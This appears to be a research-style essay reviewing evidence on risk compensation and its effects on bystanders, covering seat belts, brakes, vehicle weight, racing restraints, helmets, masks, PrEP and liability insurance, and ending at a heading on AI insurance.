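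Drivers are also more likely to buckle up when conditions are bad, so a simple comparison could make belts look dangerous. To avoid this, Cohen and Einav used the laws as an *instrument*, counting only the changes in belt use that the laws caused. Primary laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary laws, which let police issue a fine only after stopping the driver for something else, raised it by about 11.

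Cohen and Einav estimated that each additional percentage point of seat belt use saved 136 lives a year. They estimated that raising national use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, compared with the federal government's estimate of 5,536. They found no statistically significant effect on deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. They could reproduce earlier findings that belted drivers compensate by driving less carefully, but only by ignoring the fact that drivers choose when to wear belts.

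*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis and extended it to 2019, which added 21 states that upgraded from secondary to primary laws. Primary laws reduced occupant deaths per mile driven by 5% to 9%. Death rates showed no unusual trend before a primary law and dropped when it took effect, which makes it less likely that states timed their laws to changes already under way. Most, but not all, of the estimates for people outside cars were close to zero. The table converts some of the results into approximate percentages.

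| Law and method | Years | Deaths inside vehicles | Deaths outside vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| New primary law, death rate | 1983–1997 | −5% | −2% |
| New primary law, death rate | 1983–2019 | −9% | −4% |
| New primary law, logarithm of death rate | 1983–1997 | −5% | +10% |
| New primary law, logarithm of death rate | 1983–2019 | −7% | +8% |
| Upgrade to primary, weighted by population | 1983–1997 | −1% | +14% |
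| Upgrade to primary, weighted by population | 1983–2019 | −4% | +3% |

Of the figures in the last column, only the 10% and 14% increases are statistically distinguishable from zero, and the 10% only weakly. Both shrink when the data extend to 2019. The logarithmic version in Cohen and Einav's original article gives a similar increase of about 8%. The belt studies are therefore much stronger evidence against Peltzman's complete offset than against some harm to pedestrians.

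Cohen and Einav put deaths at roughly 35,000 a year inside vehicles and 5,000 outside. If the estimate in the fourth row of the table were right and applied to the whole country, primary laws would prevent about 2,400 occupant deaths a year and cause about 400 more deaths among people outside vehicles. Total deaths would fall by about 2,000, even though people outside vehicles would be worse off.

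In *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, Maheshri and Winston (2026) think that much of the field has overestimated how much seat belts reduce deaths. Crash tests and studies of police reports suggest that wearing a belt cuts deaths by 40% to 60%, while studies of whole states suggest about 10%. They attribute the gap to methods that ignore how drivers react to belts and examine only crashes that happened. They acknowledge that the studies measure different effects but say this can't explain the gap.

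In states without a seat belt law, about 30% of people wore belts. If a belt cuts the wearer's risk of death by 45%, a primary law that raises belt use by 22 percentage points should cut occupant deaths by about 11%. The measured fall was modestly smaller, at 5% to 9%. More careless driving could explain the difference, in which case deaths outside cars should have risen too. Cautious people may also be the quickest to obey, so that many of the drivers who start wearing belts because of the law were unlikely to crash anyway.

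### Brakes that a driver can feel

A seat belt matters only in a crash, but a driver can notice and use better brakes or a stronger engine on every trip.

In one experiment, drivers waited in a stationary car and decided how late they could still cross in front of an approaching one. Setting the car to accelerate harder would have added 0.50 seconds to their safety margin, but they accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, which offset 74% of the gain. Science Serving Society's *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a book chapter by the traffic researcher Leonard Evans, describes the experiment along with dozens of other studies. Evans concludes that responses vary too widely for any single theory of compensation to explain. He puts the offset from belt laws near zero and thinks the laws may even make drivers slightly more careful, because fastening a belt reminds them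 that crashes happen.

Anti-lock brakes stop a car's wheels from locking when the driver brakes hard, so the car can still steer and usually stops in a shorter distance. According to a German forecast in 1986, fitting them to every car could reduce severe crashes by 10% to 15%. To see how drivers would respond to the new brakes, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without them. People who choose safer cars may also drive differently, and random assignment kept that from skewing the comparison.

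The taxis with anti-lock brakes had fewer crashes of some types and more of others, with no net change. The project's own account, *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, draws on crash data from 1981 to 1983 and on observations of driving and attitudes from 1985 and 1986. It identifies six ways drivers compensated, among them paying less attention because they felt safer, and concludes that the brakes will remain ineffective in the long run. The additional crashes were less severe than the ones the brakes prevented, so Evans thinks total harm still fell, but by less than the engineers had expected.

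Later evidence on how people drive with anti-lock brakes is mixed. In *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes*, researchers observed taxis on their way to an airport and found that those with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead more closely but did not go faster. Heavy traffic may have kept everyone from driving as fast as they liked. NHTSA, the US road safety agency, lent people cars fitted with recording instruments for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. None of its measures of driving differed significantly between the two months.

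But NHTSA also reports crash studies in which cars with anti-lock brakes had enough extra single-vehicle crashes to nearly cancel the brakes' safety advantage. If drivers weren't taking more risks, some may have been using unfamiliar brakes badly. An offset like this is not, on its own, evidence that drivers chose to be less careful.

The total also doesn't show who was hit. In crash records from five American states, cars with anti-lock brakes had a 22% lower risk of hitting a pedestrian, relative to their risk of other crashes, with a standard error of 11 points. On wet roads, cars with these brakes were 32% less likely to run into the vehicle in front and 30% more likely to be struck from behind. A car that stops sooner leaves less room for the driver behind, who had no say in the choice of brakes, so the extra collisions from behind offset part of the reduction in collisions at the front.

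Pedestrians seem to benefit more from brakes than from most things people buy for their own safety, and other motorists can benefit too. Matthes (2013) found in a large set of German accidents that anti-lock brakes and electronic stability programmes reduce the damage when a different driver causes the crash. Matthes argues that an unregulated market would probably supply too few of these systems, because buyers don't count the benefit to others.

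Pedestrians may also react to measures meant to protect them. Evans describes a five-year study of 400 painted crosswalks and 400 unpainted ones. Drivers hit 177 people in the painted crosswalks and 31 in the unpainted ones. After adjusting for the number of people crossing, the painted crosswalks were still about twice as dangerous. Evans suspects that the paint made pedestrians feel safer without making drivers more careful. The city may also have chosen to paint the more dangerous crossings.

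### Airbags and the people who buy them

An airbag doesn't change how a car handles, so drivers can't test it in ordinary driving, but by the 1990s most buyers knew whether their car had one. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) describes a dispute over whether airbags led people to drive more aggressively. Peterson, Hoffer and Millner found in 1995 that injury claims on car models rose after manufacturers fitted airbags, which suggested that drivers had become more aggressive. In 2003 Harless and Hoffer questioned that result because the earlier data included daily rental cars. Renters may drive differently from owners, so a change in how many airbag cars went to rental companies could raise claims even if no owner drove less carefully.

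Winston and colleagues thought it best to follow individual drivers. They surveyed 1,307 drivers in Washington State and matched them to accident records for 1992 to 1996, when airbags and anti-lock brakes were still optional on many cars. During that time, 271 of the drivers switched to a car with an airbag and 270 to one with anti-lock brakes.

Buyers of airbags and anti-lock brakes probably tended to be careful already. Married drivers were more likely to have both, and drivers with some college education were more likely to have airbags. Winston and colleagues found no sign that people with bad driving records, or others whom insurers consider risky, were especially keen on either. A simple comparison of cars with and without airbags would then attribute the effects of the owners' caution to the airbags. The bias may have run the other way in Germany, where insurers found higher crash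 rates for cars with anti-lock brakes, possibly because riskier drivers bought them.

After adjusting for which drivers bought each device, Winston and colleagues found that neither device had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers were trading the added safety for faster trips, but their estimates are too imprecise to really support this. They estimated that an airbag reduced the chance of an accident with evident injuries by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a 70% fall to a 30% rise. Federal engineers had predicted a 20% reduction in injuries and up to 40% in deaths. The 20% estimate would mean that drivers offset half the predicted gain if the benchmark is 40%, and none of it if the benchmark is 20%.

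The sample had 646 accidents, of which only 16 caused evident injuries or worse and few involved pedestrians or cyclists. It is better evidence of who buys safety equipment than of how the equipment affects people outside the car.

### Weight

A heavier vehicle can shift harm onto other people, as a levee does, even if nobody drives differently. Suppose two 3,000-pound cars, each travelling at 40 miles an hour, collide head-on and lock together. Both stop, so each car's speed changes by 40 miles an hour. If one driver had bought a 4,000-pound vehicle instead, the wreck would keep moving in the heavier vehicle's direction at about 6 miles an hour. The heavier vehicle's speed would change by 34 miles an hour and the lighter one's by 46, so the buyer would protect himself partly by making the crash worse for the other driver.

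Anderson and Auffhammer estimated in 2014 that being hit by a vehicle 1,000 pounds heavier raises the risk of death by 40% to 50%, for a given weight of one's own vehicle. In a 2004 study of American crashes, White found that for every fatal crash the occupants of large vehicles avoided, there were at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people, including pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in smaller cars. On those figures, choosing a large vehicle fails both tests, because it increases total deaths as well as deaths among outsiders.

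Maheshri and Winston object that Anderson and Auffhammer's study relies on police reports, which cover only vehicles that have crashed. The chance that a vehicle kills someone is its chance of crashing multiplied by the chance of a death once it has crashed, and weight could affect both. The study understates the danger to others if people in heavy vehicles feel safe and crash more often, and overstates it if they crash less often. This objection is serious for setting a tax on weight. It matters less for displacement, which concerns what happens in a given collision, although heavier vehicles might still tend to be in harder crashes for reasons other than weight.

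Some older evidence suggests that drivers respond to the weight of their cars. A driver in a crash between two small cars was 2.35 times as likely to die or suffer a serious injury as one in a crash between two large cars. Yet per car on the road, and adjusted for drivers' ages, crashes between small cars caused 30% fewer deaths and injuries than crashes between large cars, according to the Science Serving Society chapter. Small cars must therefore have collided with each other far less often. Their drivers may have been more careful because they felt exposed, or they may have driven fewer miles or kept to slower roads. If caution explains the difference, people who switch to heavier vehicles endanger others both through the added weight and by driving less carefully.

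### How much harm to outsiders the data could miss

In theory, pedestrian deaths are a sensitive sign of careless driving, but there are few of them to count. About 5,000 people a year die outside vehicles, so a belt law that raised those deaths by 5% nationwide would kill 250 more people a year, an effect that would be hard to see in most of the state comparisons. One version of Anderson and colleagues' analysis estimates that new primary laws reduce deaths outside vehicles by 4%, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about 20% to a rise of about 13%. Pooling all primary laws, new and upgraded, narrows the range and makes a rise of more than about 10% hard to reconcile with the data.

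The best reading of the evidence on seat belts is that they greatly benefited occupants and did little or no harm to people outside the car. Drivers changed their behaviour more clearly in response to anti-lock brakes, but pedestrians in their path may still have benefited, because the brakes make a car less dangerous to whatever is in front of it. Extra weight makes a car more dangerous to others, and it can explain why the car's occupants do better even if the driver is no more careful. For people outside the car, a measure's effect in a collision has mattered at least as much as the driver's reaction to it.

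## What helmets, racing equipment and vaccines did to behaviour

If better protection makes anyone more reckless, the effect should show up in racing, where taking more risk can win a race rather than just save a few minutes. Racing also avoids many of the problems with studying public roads. In NASCAR, the main American stock-car series, the cars are similar, the rules require safety equipment, and races rarely run in the rain. The economist Russell Sobel told Insurance Journal (*Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor*, 2007) that he could observe the same drivers on the same tracks in the same weather as their cars became safer.

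### Crashes and injuries in motor racing

Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, found strong evidence that NASCAR drivers drive more recklessly when their cars are safer. Building Speed's *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect* (2015) reports that a 10% improvement in safety led to about 2% more reckless driving, which was not enough to increase injuries. If this means a 10% lower chance of injury in each crash and 2% more crashes, then injuries fall by about 8%, and the more reckless driving offsets a little under a fifth of the safety gain.

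Sobel and Nesbit also followed five drivers with long careers, including Richard Petty, since people who enter only a few races may drive differently from regulars. These five crashed more as their cars became safer. They were also getting older, which could explain part of the increase.

Potter estimates in *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* that safety changes in Formula One between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average, possibly because drivers responded by taking more risks.

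Pope and Tollison (2010) found in *Rubbin' Is Racin'* that requiring NASCAR drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint led to more accidents per race and put spectators and pit crews at greater risk. In a hard crash, seat belts hold the driver's body while his head keeps moving, which can fracture the base of his skull. The restraint makes his head and body move together. In a passage quoted by Econlib, Pope and Tollison wrote that it "almost completely eliminated serious driver injury". Drivers are therefore safer overall despite the extra crashes, but the restraint does nothing to protect people near the track.

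NASCAR's *A legacy of safety* dates the restraint rule to 2001 and says tracks began replacing their concrete walls the following year. Drivers became safer in two ways at nearly the same time, and either change, or both, could have made them bolder. ABC News' *Crashing Lessons From NASCAR* reported that crashes had become more common over five years, but injuries had fallen and no driver had died in 3,000 crashes.

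Spectators buy tickets and pit crews work for the teams, so they aren't strictly outsiders. But the restraint doesn't protect them, and they have no say in when a driver attempts a risky pass.

### Bicycle helmets

A bicycle helmet also protects only the person wearing it, so pedestrians would be worse off if it made cyclists ride faster.

*Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (Gamble and Walker, 2016) tested whether a helmet makes people bolder even when they aren't cycling. The researchers told 80 people that the experiment tracked eye movements, and mounted the eye tracker on either a bicycle helmet or a baseball cap, chosen at random. The participants then played a computer game in which each press of a button inflated a balloon and earned imaginary money. The balloon could burst on any press from the 1st to the 128th, and a burst wiped out the earnings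 for that round.

Helmet wearers averaged 40 presses on the rounds when the balloon survived, compared with 31 for cap wearers. They also scored higher on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking. The helmet could not make the game safer, so Gamble and Walker suggest that it made people think of protection and become more willing to take risks in general.

If every bursting point is equally likely, a player earns the most on average by aiming for 64 presses. Both groups were too cautious, and the helmet group came closer to this best strategy, so the helmet wearers were not exactly reckless. The experimenter who fitted the equipment also knew which group each person was in and could have influenced them unintentionally.

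On real bicycles, a helmet's effect on speed seems to depend on whether the rider normally wears one. In *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, Phillips, Fyhri and Sagberg (2011) had 35 cyclists in Oslo ride downhill with or without a helmet. Those who normally wore one rode more slowly without it, while the others rode at the same speed either way. Phillips and colleagues concluded that regular wearers feel safer in a helmet and compensate by going faster.

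Esmaeilikia, Radun and colleagues (2018) argue in *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* that slowing down without a helmet doesn't show that people speed up when they start wearing one. Regular wearers may slow down because they feel uneasy without familiar equipment. In a later Norwegian experiment, Fyhri and colleagues gave non-wearers time to get used to helmets, and these cyclists still did not slow down when they took the helmets off. This experiment is more relevant to helmet laws, because those laws mainly affect people who don't already wear helmets.

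Esmaeilikia and colleagues reviewed 23 studies. They counted 18 as evidence against risk compensation, two as evidence for it and three as mixed. In ten of the studies, helmet wearers behaved more safely than other cyclists.

This count is less decisive than it looks. Only three of the studies measured how the same cyclists rode with and without a helmet. Most of the others compared wearers with non-wearers, and cautious people are probably more likely to wear helmets. One study measured risk-taking by whether schoolchildren smoked, drank, skipped school or bullied others, which has little to do with how a helmet affects them.

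A helmet law gives a better comparison, because it puts helmets on people who would not have chosen them. In New South Wales, helmet use among cyclists aged 16 and over rose from 25% to 77% after a law took effect, and compliance with traffic rules rose slightly. Esmaeilikia and colleagues left this result out of their count because the report was not peer-reviewed. Some less careful riders may also have given up cycling to avoid wearing a helmet.

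Researchers have often cited weak evidence for risk compensation without checking it. Messiah and colleagues (2012) observed cyclists in Bordeaux and found that men wearing helmets averaged 19.2 km/h, compared with 16.8 km/h for men without them. Radun, Radun and colleagues (2018), in *Risk compensation and bicycle helmets*, point out that nobody had measured the men's speed before they had helmets. Men wore helmets in only about 5% of the observations, and they may have worn them for fast weekend rides but not for slow rides to work. Of 20 publications that cited the Bordeaux study, 15 treated it as evidence of risk compensation. Two of the critics admit making the same mistake in an earlier report.

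One of the two studies that the review counted in favour of compensation measured how drivers behaved around a cyclist. In 2007 Ian Walker, who later co-wrote the balloon study, reported that drivers overtaking his bicycle passed closer on average when he wore a helmet. If drivers respond this way, a cyclist's protection makes other people less careful, and the cyclist bears the extra risk.

Olivier and Walter reanalysed Walker's data in 2013. They found that the effect was small and that the helmet made no clear difference to how often drivers came within a metre. The difference in passing distance appeared among drivers who passed more than two metres away, where a few centimetres probably matter little. Walker also knew when he was wearing the helmet and may have ridden differently. Olivier also co-wrote the review, so the reanalysis and the review are not fully independent.

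### Masks, vaccines and HIV drugs

A face mask can protect the people around its wearer, but it may protect them less if it leads them to come closer. *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* found that people do come closer, but that this offsets at most part of the mask's protection. Like Walker's study of drivers, it tested whether people behave differently towards someone else who is wearing protection.

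*Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Yan, Bayham and colleagues, 2021) used location data from phones and other devices to measure how Americans' behaviour changed after states and counties ordered them to wear masks. People under the orders spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average and visited some businesses more often, particularly restaurants. The study is good evidence that people changed their behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the overall effect was to raise or lower transmission, because the masks may have prevented more infections than the extra outings caused.

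Voluntary mask-wearing seems to go with more caution. Clemson News' *The safer you feel, the less safely you might behave* describes a study done early in the pandemic in places that did not require masks outdoors. People who wore masks anyway kept farther from others than people who did not. The article suggests that people who freely choose one precaution go on to take others, while a rule may provoke people to break it. A simpler explanation is that careful people both wear masks and keep their distance.

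There are similar worries about PrEP, a drug that people without HIV take to avoid catching it. *Give PrEP a chance* distinguishes risk compensation from *disinhibition*, in which people lose the self-restraint that normally keeps them from taking risks. Someone who has unsafe sex because he is drunk, for example, is disinhibited rather than responding to protection.

Even when people compensate, the harm that a drug is meant to prevent can still fall. Suppose, using invented figures, that PrEP cuts a man's chance of catching HIV by 90% each time he has sex without a condom, and that he then has sex without one twice as often. His risk of HIV falls by 80%. But PrEP does not prevent syphilis or gonorrhoea, so his risk of those roughly doubles. His partners are safer from HIV but more exposed to the other infections, and a study that counted only HIV cases would miss that added exposure.

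The HPV vaccine, which protects against a sexually transmitted virus that can cause cervical cancer, raised fears that vaccinated teenagers would have riskier sex. Researchers have generally found no such change.

### A fixed target for risk

The psychologist Gerald Wilde developed a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, in which people act to keep the risk they feel at a target level. Vrolix (2006) explains in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* that, under this theory, a country's long-run accident rate would depend only on how much risk its people tolerate, so a safety measure that did not change their target would have no lasting effect. Wilde therefore proposed changing the target by rewarding people who drive safely and punishing those who don't.

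Homeostasis would be very bad for outsiders. Suppose a restraint halves the chance that a crash kills the driver. He would have to crash twice as often to return to his original risk of death, which would double the danger to bystanders, whom the restraint does not protect.

Wilde's supporters often cite Sweden's 1967 switch from driving on the left to the right. Building Speed reports that car insurance claims fell by 40% for six weeks and then returned to normal, while deaths took two years to return to their earlier level. Drivers may have gone back to their target level of risk once the switch stopped frightening them, but people are also careful when learning something new and relax with practice, whether or not they have a target.

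Critics say Wilde does not explain how people set their target or how anyone could measure it. If deaths fall after a new safety law, a defender can always say that the target must have fallen too, so no result could count against the theory.

A stricter version, in which the target stays the same and accidents return to their old level, can be tested, but the evidence is mostly against it. Vrolix describes a 1991 study by William Evans and John Graham, who found that American seat-belt laws cut deaths among car occupants by about 8%. They rejected risk homeostasis because engineers had predicted a similar drop, although they also found some increase in deaths outside cars. NASCAR drivers don't fit the strict version either, because they offset only part of their safety gain. The exception is Potter's Formula One drivers, who do fit it.

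Some critics also reject the milder theory, risk compensation. Pless published a rebuttal of it in 2016, which Radun and colleagues cite to support their view that there is no strong evidence for risk compensation among helmeted cyclists. Their view is fair for helmets, but the racing evidence makes it hard to dismiss risk compensation in every setting.

### When people compensate

Hedlund proposed four conditions that make compensation more likely, which Vrolix sets out in detail. People have to notice the safety measure. It has to affect them, physically or by making them feel safer. They need a motive to take more risk and enough freedom to act on it.

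A NASCAR driver meets all four conditions. He puts on the restraint before every race, it greatly reduces his chance of serious injury, he wants to win, and he decides for himself whether to go for a gap between cars. *Notes on risk compensation* makes a similar point about motive, suggesting that racing drivers compensate more than ordinary drivers because they are further from the point where more risk stops being useful.

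A cyclist notices a helmet, but someone riding to work gains little by arriving a minute earlier, and on a flat road his legs may limit his speed more than fear does. The mask orders came when many people badly wanted to go out, so they had a stronger motive than the cyclist, which could explain why they visited more restaurants. A teenager who has had the HPV vaccine feels no different, and the cancer it prevents is probably too remote to have made her more cautious before.

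The balloon experiment partly challenges the first condition. The participants almost certainly noticed the helmet, but they thought it was there to hold an eye tracker. If the result is real, people may respond to safety equipment without thinking of it as protection.

Crashes increased after NASCAR required the restraint, even though drivers can't feel it working until they crash. This doesn't fit easily with another common rule, that people compensate more for measures that prevent accidents than for measures that make injuries less severe. Elvik, one of the researchers whose work Vrolix reviews, expects this pattern, and it fits much of the evidence on brakes and seat belts. Drivers with a strong enough motive may compensate even for a measure they can't feel working.

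Motive is also the hardest of Hedlund's conditions to check. When people compensate, researchers can easily say afterwards that they must have had a good reason to, which makes the explanation as hard to disprove as Wilde's target level of risk. Racing is a better test because what a driver stands to gain is clear before the race.

Freedom to act is easier to observe, and officials can limit it without taking away the protection. NASCAR can suspend a driver who wrecks a rival on purpose, as it did with Matt Kenseth in 2015. The threat of suspension gives drivers a reason to hold back even when they no longer expect a crash to hurt them.

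## Whether insuring against liability increases harm to others

A racing driver who wrecks a rival on purpose may be suspended, whereas a company that injures an outsider mainly risks a lawsuit, which it can insure against.

Suppose the background-check company's agent mistakenly attributes a stranger's conviction to an applicant, she loses the job, and a court awards her $60,000. If the company has a liability policy with a $5,000 deductible, it pays the first $5,000 and the insurer pays the other $55,000. The company may also lose a customer and face a higher premium next year. The policy helps the applicant collect, but it also gave the company less reason to check that the conviction was hers.

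Lawmakers once opposed liability insurance altogether because of this problem. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000) cites the jurist André Tunc's view that such insurance would have been "unthinkable" in the early nineteenth century. The Soviet Union banned it. In the United States, by contrast, liability insurers provided more than 93% of the money paid out under accident law in 1990.

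### What the insurer can see

In *On Liability and Insurance*, Shavell (1982) showed that the effect of insurance on care depends on what insurers know about their policyholders. He later illustrated this with someone who has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. A $1,000 precaution would cut the chance to 7%, reducing expected harm by $3,000. The precaution is therefore worth taking, and an uninsured person who could pay the damages would take it.

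If he has full insurance and the insurer can check for the precaution, taking it lowers his premium from $10,000 to $7,000, so he still takes it. If the insurer can't check, he pays $10,000 either way and has no reason to spend $1,000 on it.

An insurer that can't observe care can sell partial cover instead. With a $60,000 policy, the policyholder bears the other $40,000, so the precaution saves him an average of $1,200 and he takes it. The insurer can then charge $4,200, and he may well prefer this to full cover at $10,000. The insurer can also investigate after an accident and refuse to pay if the policyholder skipped the precaution. That preserves his incentive to take care, but a victim whose claim the insurer refuses can collect only what the policyholder can pay.

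Under a negligence rule, buying insurance in order to be careless would make little sense. In this example, insuring against being found negligent would cost $10,000, while avoiding negligence would cost only $1,000. Companies still buy cover because courts make mistakes and employees don't always do as they are told. Shavell expects policies to exclude negligence that the company could easily have controlled, such as a deliberate decision to ignore a safety regulation.

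Shavell (1986) explains in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that these incentives change when the injurer is judgment-proof, meaning he can't pay all the damages he owes. Someone with $20,000 can't lose more than that, so in the same example the precaution saves him an average of only $600, and he skips it even without insurance. He also has little reason to buy insurance, because $8,000 of the $10,000 premium would cover damages he couldn't have paid.

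The table extends the example to full insurance for both people. It assumes that victims always sue and win, and that each person has the policy shown, even if he would not have chosen to buy it.

| Injurer's assets | Insurance | Takes the precaution | Expected harm | Expected payment to victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough to pay | None | Yes | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| Enough to pay | Premium reflects care | Yes | $7,000 | $7,000 |
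| Enough to pay | Fixed premium | No | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $20,000 | None | No | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| $20,000 | Premium reflects care | Yes | $7,000 | $7,000 |
| $20,000 | Fixed premium | No | $10,000 | $10,000 |

In this example, insurance increases harm only when the injurer could have paid the damages himself and the premium doesn't depend on how careful he is. The poorer injurer was already skipping the precaution, so insurance at a fixed premium helps his victim collect without making an accident more likely. But if the precaution cost $500, he would take it when uninsured, to save $600, and drop it once he had full cover at a fixed premium.

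Insurance can also lead people to do less of a dangerous activity. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with $100 million in assets considers building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of harm. Without insurance, the company takes into account only the $100 million it could lose. With full cover, its premium reflects all the expected harm, so it builds the plant only if the benefits are at least that large.

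Shavell concludes that liability insurance is good for society when injurers can pay, even if it makes them somewhat less careful. Injurers get protection they want, and victims don't mind because they are fully compensated. But outsiders won't always be fully compensated. Shavell acknowledges that money can't fully make up for a death. Victims also have to know whom to sue, and the job applicant may not.

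### Compulsory car insurance and road deaths

Most American states began to require car insurance after 1970, and some adopted *no-fault* rules at the same time. Under these rules, a driver's own insurer pays for his injuries no matter who caused the crash. Most no-fault states let victims sue only when their losses pass a threshold.

*The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, working paper 2003, journal article 2004) covers all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1970 to 1998. Because people who choose to buy insurance may drive differently from people who don't, Cohen and Dehejia used compulsory insurance laws as an instrument for insurance coverage, just as Cohen and Einav had used seat-belt laws. They left out states and years with no-fault rules.

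Compulsory insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by about 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. Each percentage-point drop in that share led to about 2% more road deaths. Cohen and Dehejia attribute the increase to drivers who took less care after the law made them buy insurance.

At that rate, a typical law would raise deaths by about 5%. But when they estimated the effect of the laws on deaths directly, the results were inconsistent, and their main estimate was a small fall that could have been due to chance. They attribute this to drivers who stayed uninsured becoming more careful because they were now breaking the law. That can't account for the whole discrepancy, since the same drivers should have pulled down the 2% estimate too. Differences in the years covered may be part of it, because data on uninsured drivers begin only in 1976. The 2% figure is therefore weaker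 evidence than it first appears.

They also estimated that no-fault limits on lawsuits raised road deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 deaths a year nationwide. The effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant in a narrower comparison of the years around each law. Landes found in 1982 that no-fault laws increased deaths, but Zador and Lund repeated her analysis with more years of data and found the opposite. Cohen and Dehejia argue that the earlier studies did not separate the effect of no-fault limits from that of compulsory insurance, which states usually introduced at the same time.

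A later study, *On the Road Again*, found that increases in the minimum amount of insurance states require were associated with higher road death rates between 1982 and 2006.

Cohen and Dehejia count all road deaths, including those of insured drivers, so their results don't show how many of the extra deaths were among pedestrians. The results also don't show whether potential victims end up better off, since they are more likely to be hit but also more likely to be compensated if they are. A driver with liability insurance can still die in a crash, which gives him a strong reason to be careful. The background-check company faces no such danger when it mixes up two applicants, so insurance could affect its care more than a driver's.

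### Leaking fuel tanks

Underground fuel tanks provide more direct evidence of what happens to outsiders. Leaking fuel can spread through groundwater into the wells of people who have never used the filling station. It contains benzene, which can cause cancer after long exposure. Many stations are small businesses, and cleaning up a bad leak can cost more than all the profit they could expect to make. *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011) finds that fines work poorly on small owners because the owners can avoid paying by declaring bankruptcy.

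In the late 1980s, federal rules required tank owners to show that they had at least $1 million of coverage for each leak. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up funds to provide it. Owners typically paid these funds about $100 per tank each year, and fuel taxes supplied most of the money. An owner with an old steel tank that was likely to rust through paid the same as one with a new double-walled tank.

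By the mid-1990s, the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund going, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims. From July 1995, Michigan owners had to buy private insurance, while owners in Illinois and Indiana kept their state coverage.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) compared leaks in the three states over 14 years. After the switch, the share of Michigan tanks with leaks fell by more than 20% relative to its neighbours. That meant more than 3,000 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs.

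Private insurers charged much more for dangerous tanks. One insurer's basic annual premium in 2004 ranged from $185 for a new double-walled tank to $1,850 for a single-walled tank more than 35 years old. A past leak raised the premium by 10% to 20%. A double-walled tank cost about $3,000 more to buy, but over 30 years it would save its owner premiums worth more than $5,300 at the time of purchase. Owners responded by closing or replacing tanks before they leaked.

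The comparison avoids a common problem in insurance research, which is that people who expect losses are the most eager to buy cover. The state funds were so cheap that practically every tank owner used them, and in Michigan every owner had to leave the fund at once. Owners with private insurance might have hidden more leaks to keep their premiums down, but Yin and colleagues think this is unlikely. Owners who failed to report a suspected leak risked fines of $11,000 a day, and inspectors checked for leaks whenever an owner removed a tank.

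Only Michigan switched, however, so anything else that changed there around 1995 could have affected the result. Its tanks were also somewhat older than those in neighbouring states, which may have given owners more to gain from replacing them. Owners were insured both before and after the switch, so the study compares two ways of pricing insurance and doesn't show how many tanks would have leaked without it.

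The state funds could refuse to pay owners who broke the technical rules. A federal official told Yin and colleagues that the funds didn't always do so, partly because the public needed the sites cleaned up. Refusing to pay would have punished the owner but could have left the fuel in the ground.

### Insurers as regulators

Michigan's insurers did some of a regulator's work by making unsafe tanks expensive to keep. In 2012, Ben-Shahar and Logue argued that insurers can often do this. Like regulators, insurers have to estimate how much harm an activity will cause and decide which precautions are worth having. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the example of the National Fire Protection Association. Fire insurers founded it in 1896, and state and local governments have turned its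 safety codes into law.

Abraham and Schwarcz took a more sceptical view in 2022. Critics of regulation by insurance point to insurers that failed to control moral hazard or set prices too low to win customers. According to Trout's summary of the debate, some encouraged policyholders to avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information. This last criticism matters most for outsiders, because an insurer can reduce the claims it pays either by preventing accidents or by making them harder to prove.

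Both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm, so Trout asks when it does. He works for an AI insurer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research, according to his article. His framework starts with how careful companies would be without insurance. They may take too little care because they are judgment-proof, expect a government bailout, face intense competition or are overconfident. Insurance then makes them less careful through moral hazard, while the insurer's pricing and monitoring make them more careful. Harm falls only if the second effect is larger.

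If companies already took the right amount of care, an insurer would have nothing to improve, and any moral hazard would be a pure loss. In the table above, insurance reduced harm only for the person with $20,000, because only he had been taking too little care. A poor company may still be careful, since it may as well spend some of the money it expects to lose in a lawsuit on safety. Trout notes that this incentive matters less when accidents are rare.

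Trout also distinguishes accidents that hurt customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Outsiders can't take their business elsewhere, so they rely more than customers do on the threat of liability. Insurance can therefore do them more harm if it weakens that threat, and more good if the insurer monitors well. Trout thinks insurers can contribute most on rare disasters that hurt outsiders. But insurers have little experience to guide their prices for these risks, and he doesn't expect the AI insurance market to make that contribution without government intervention.

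### AI insurance in late 2026

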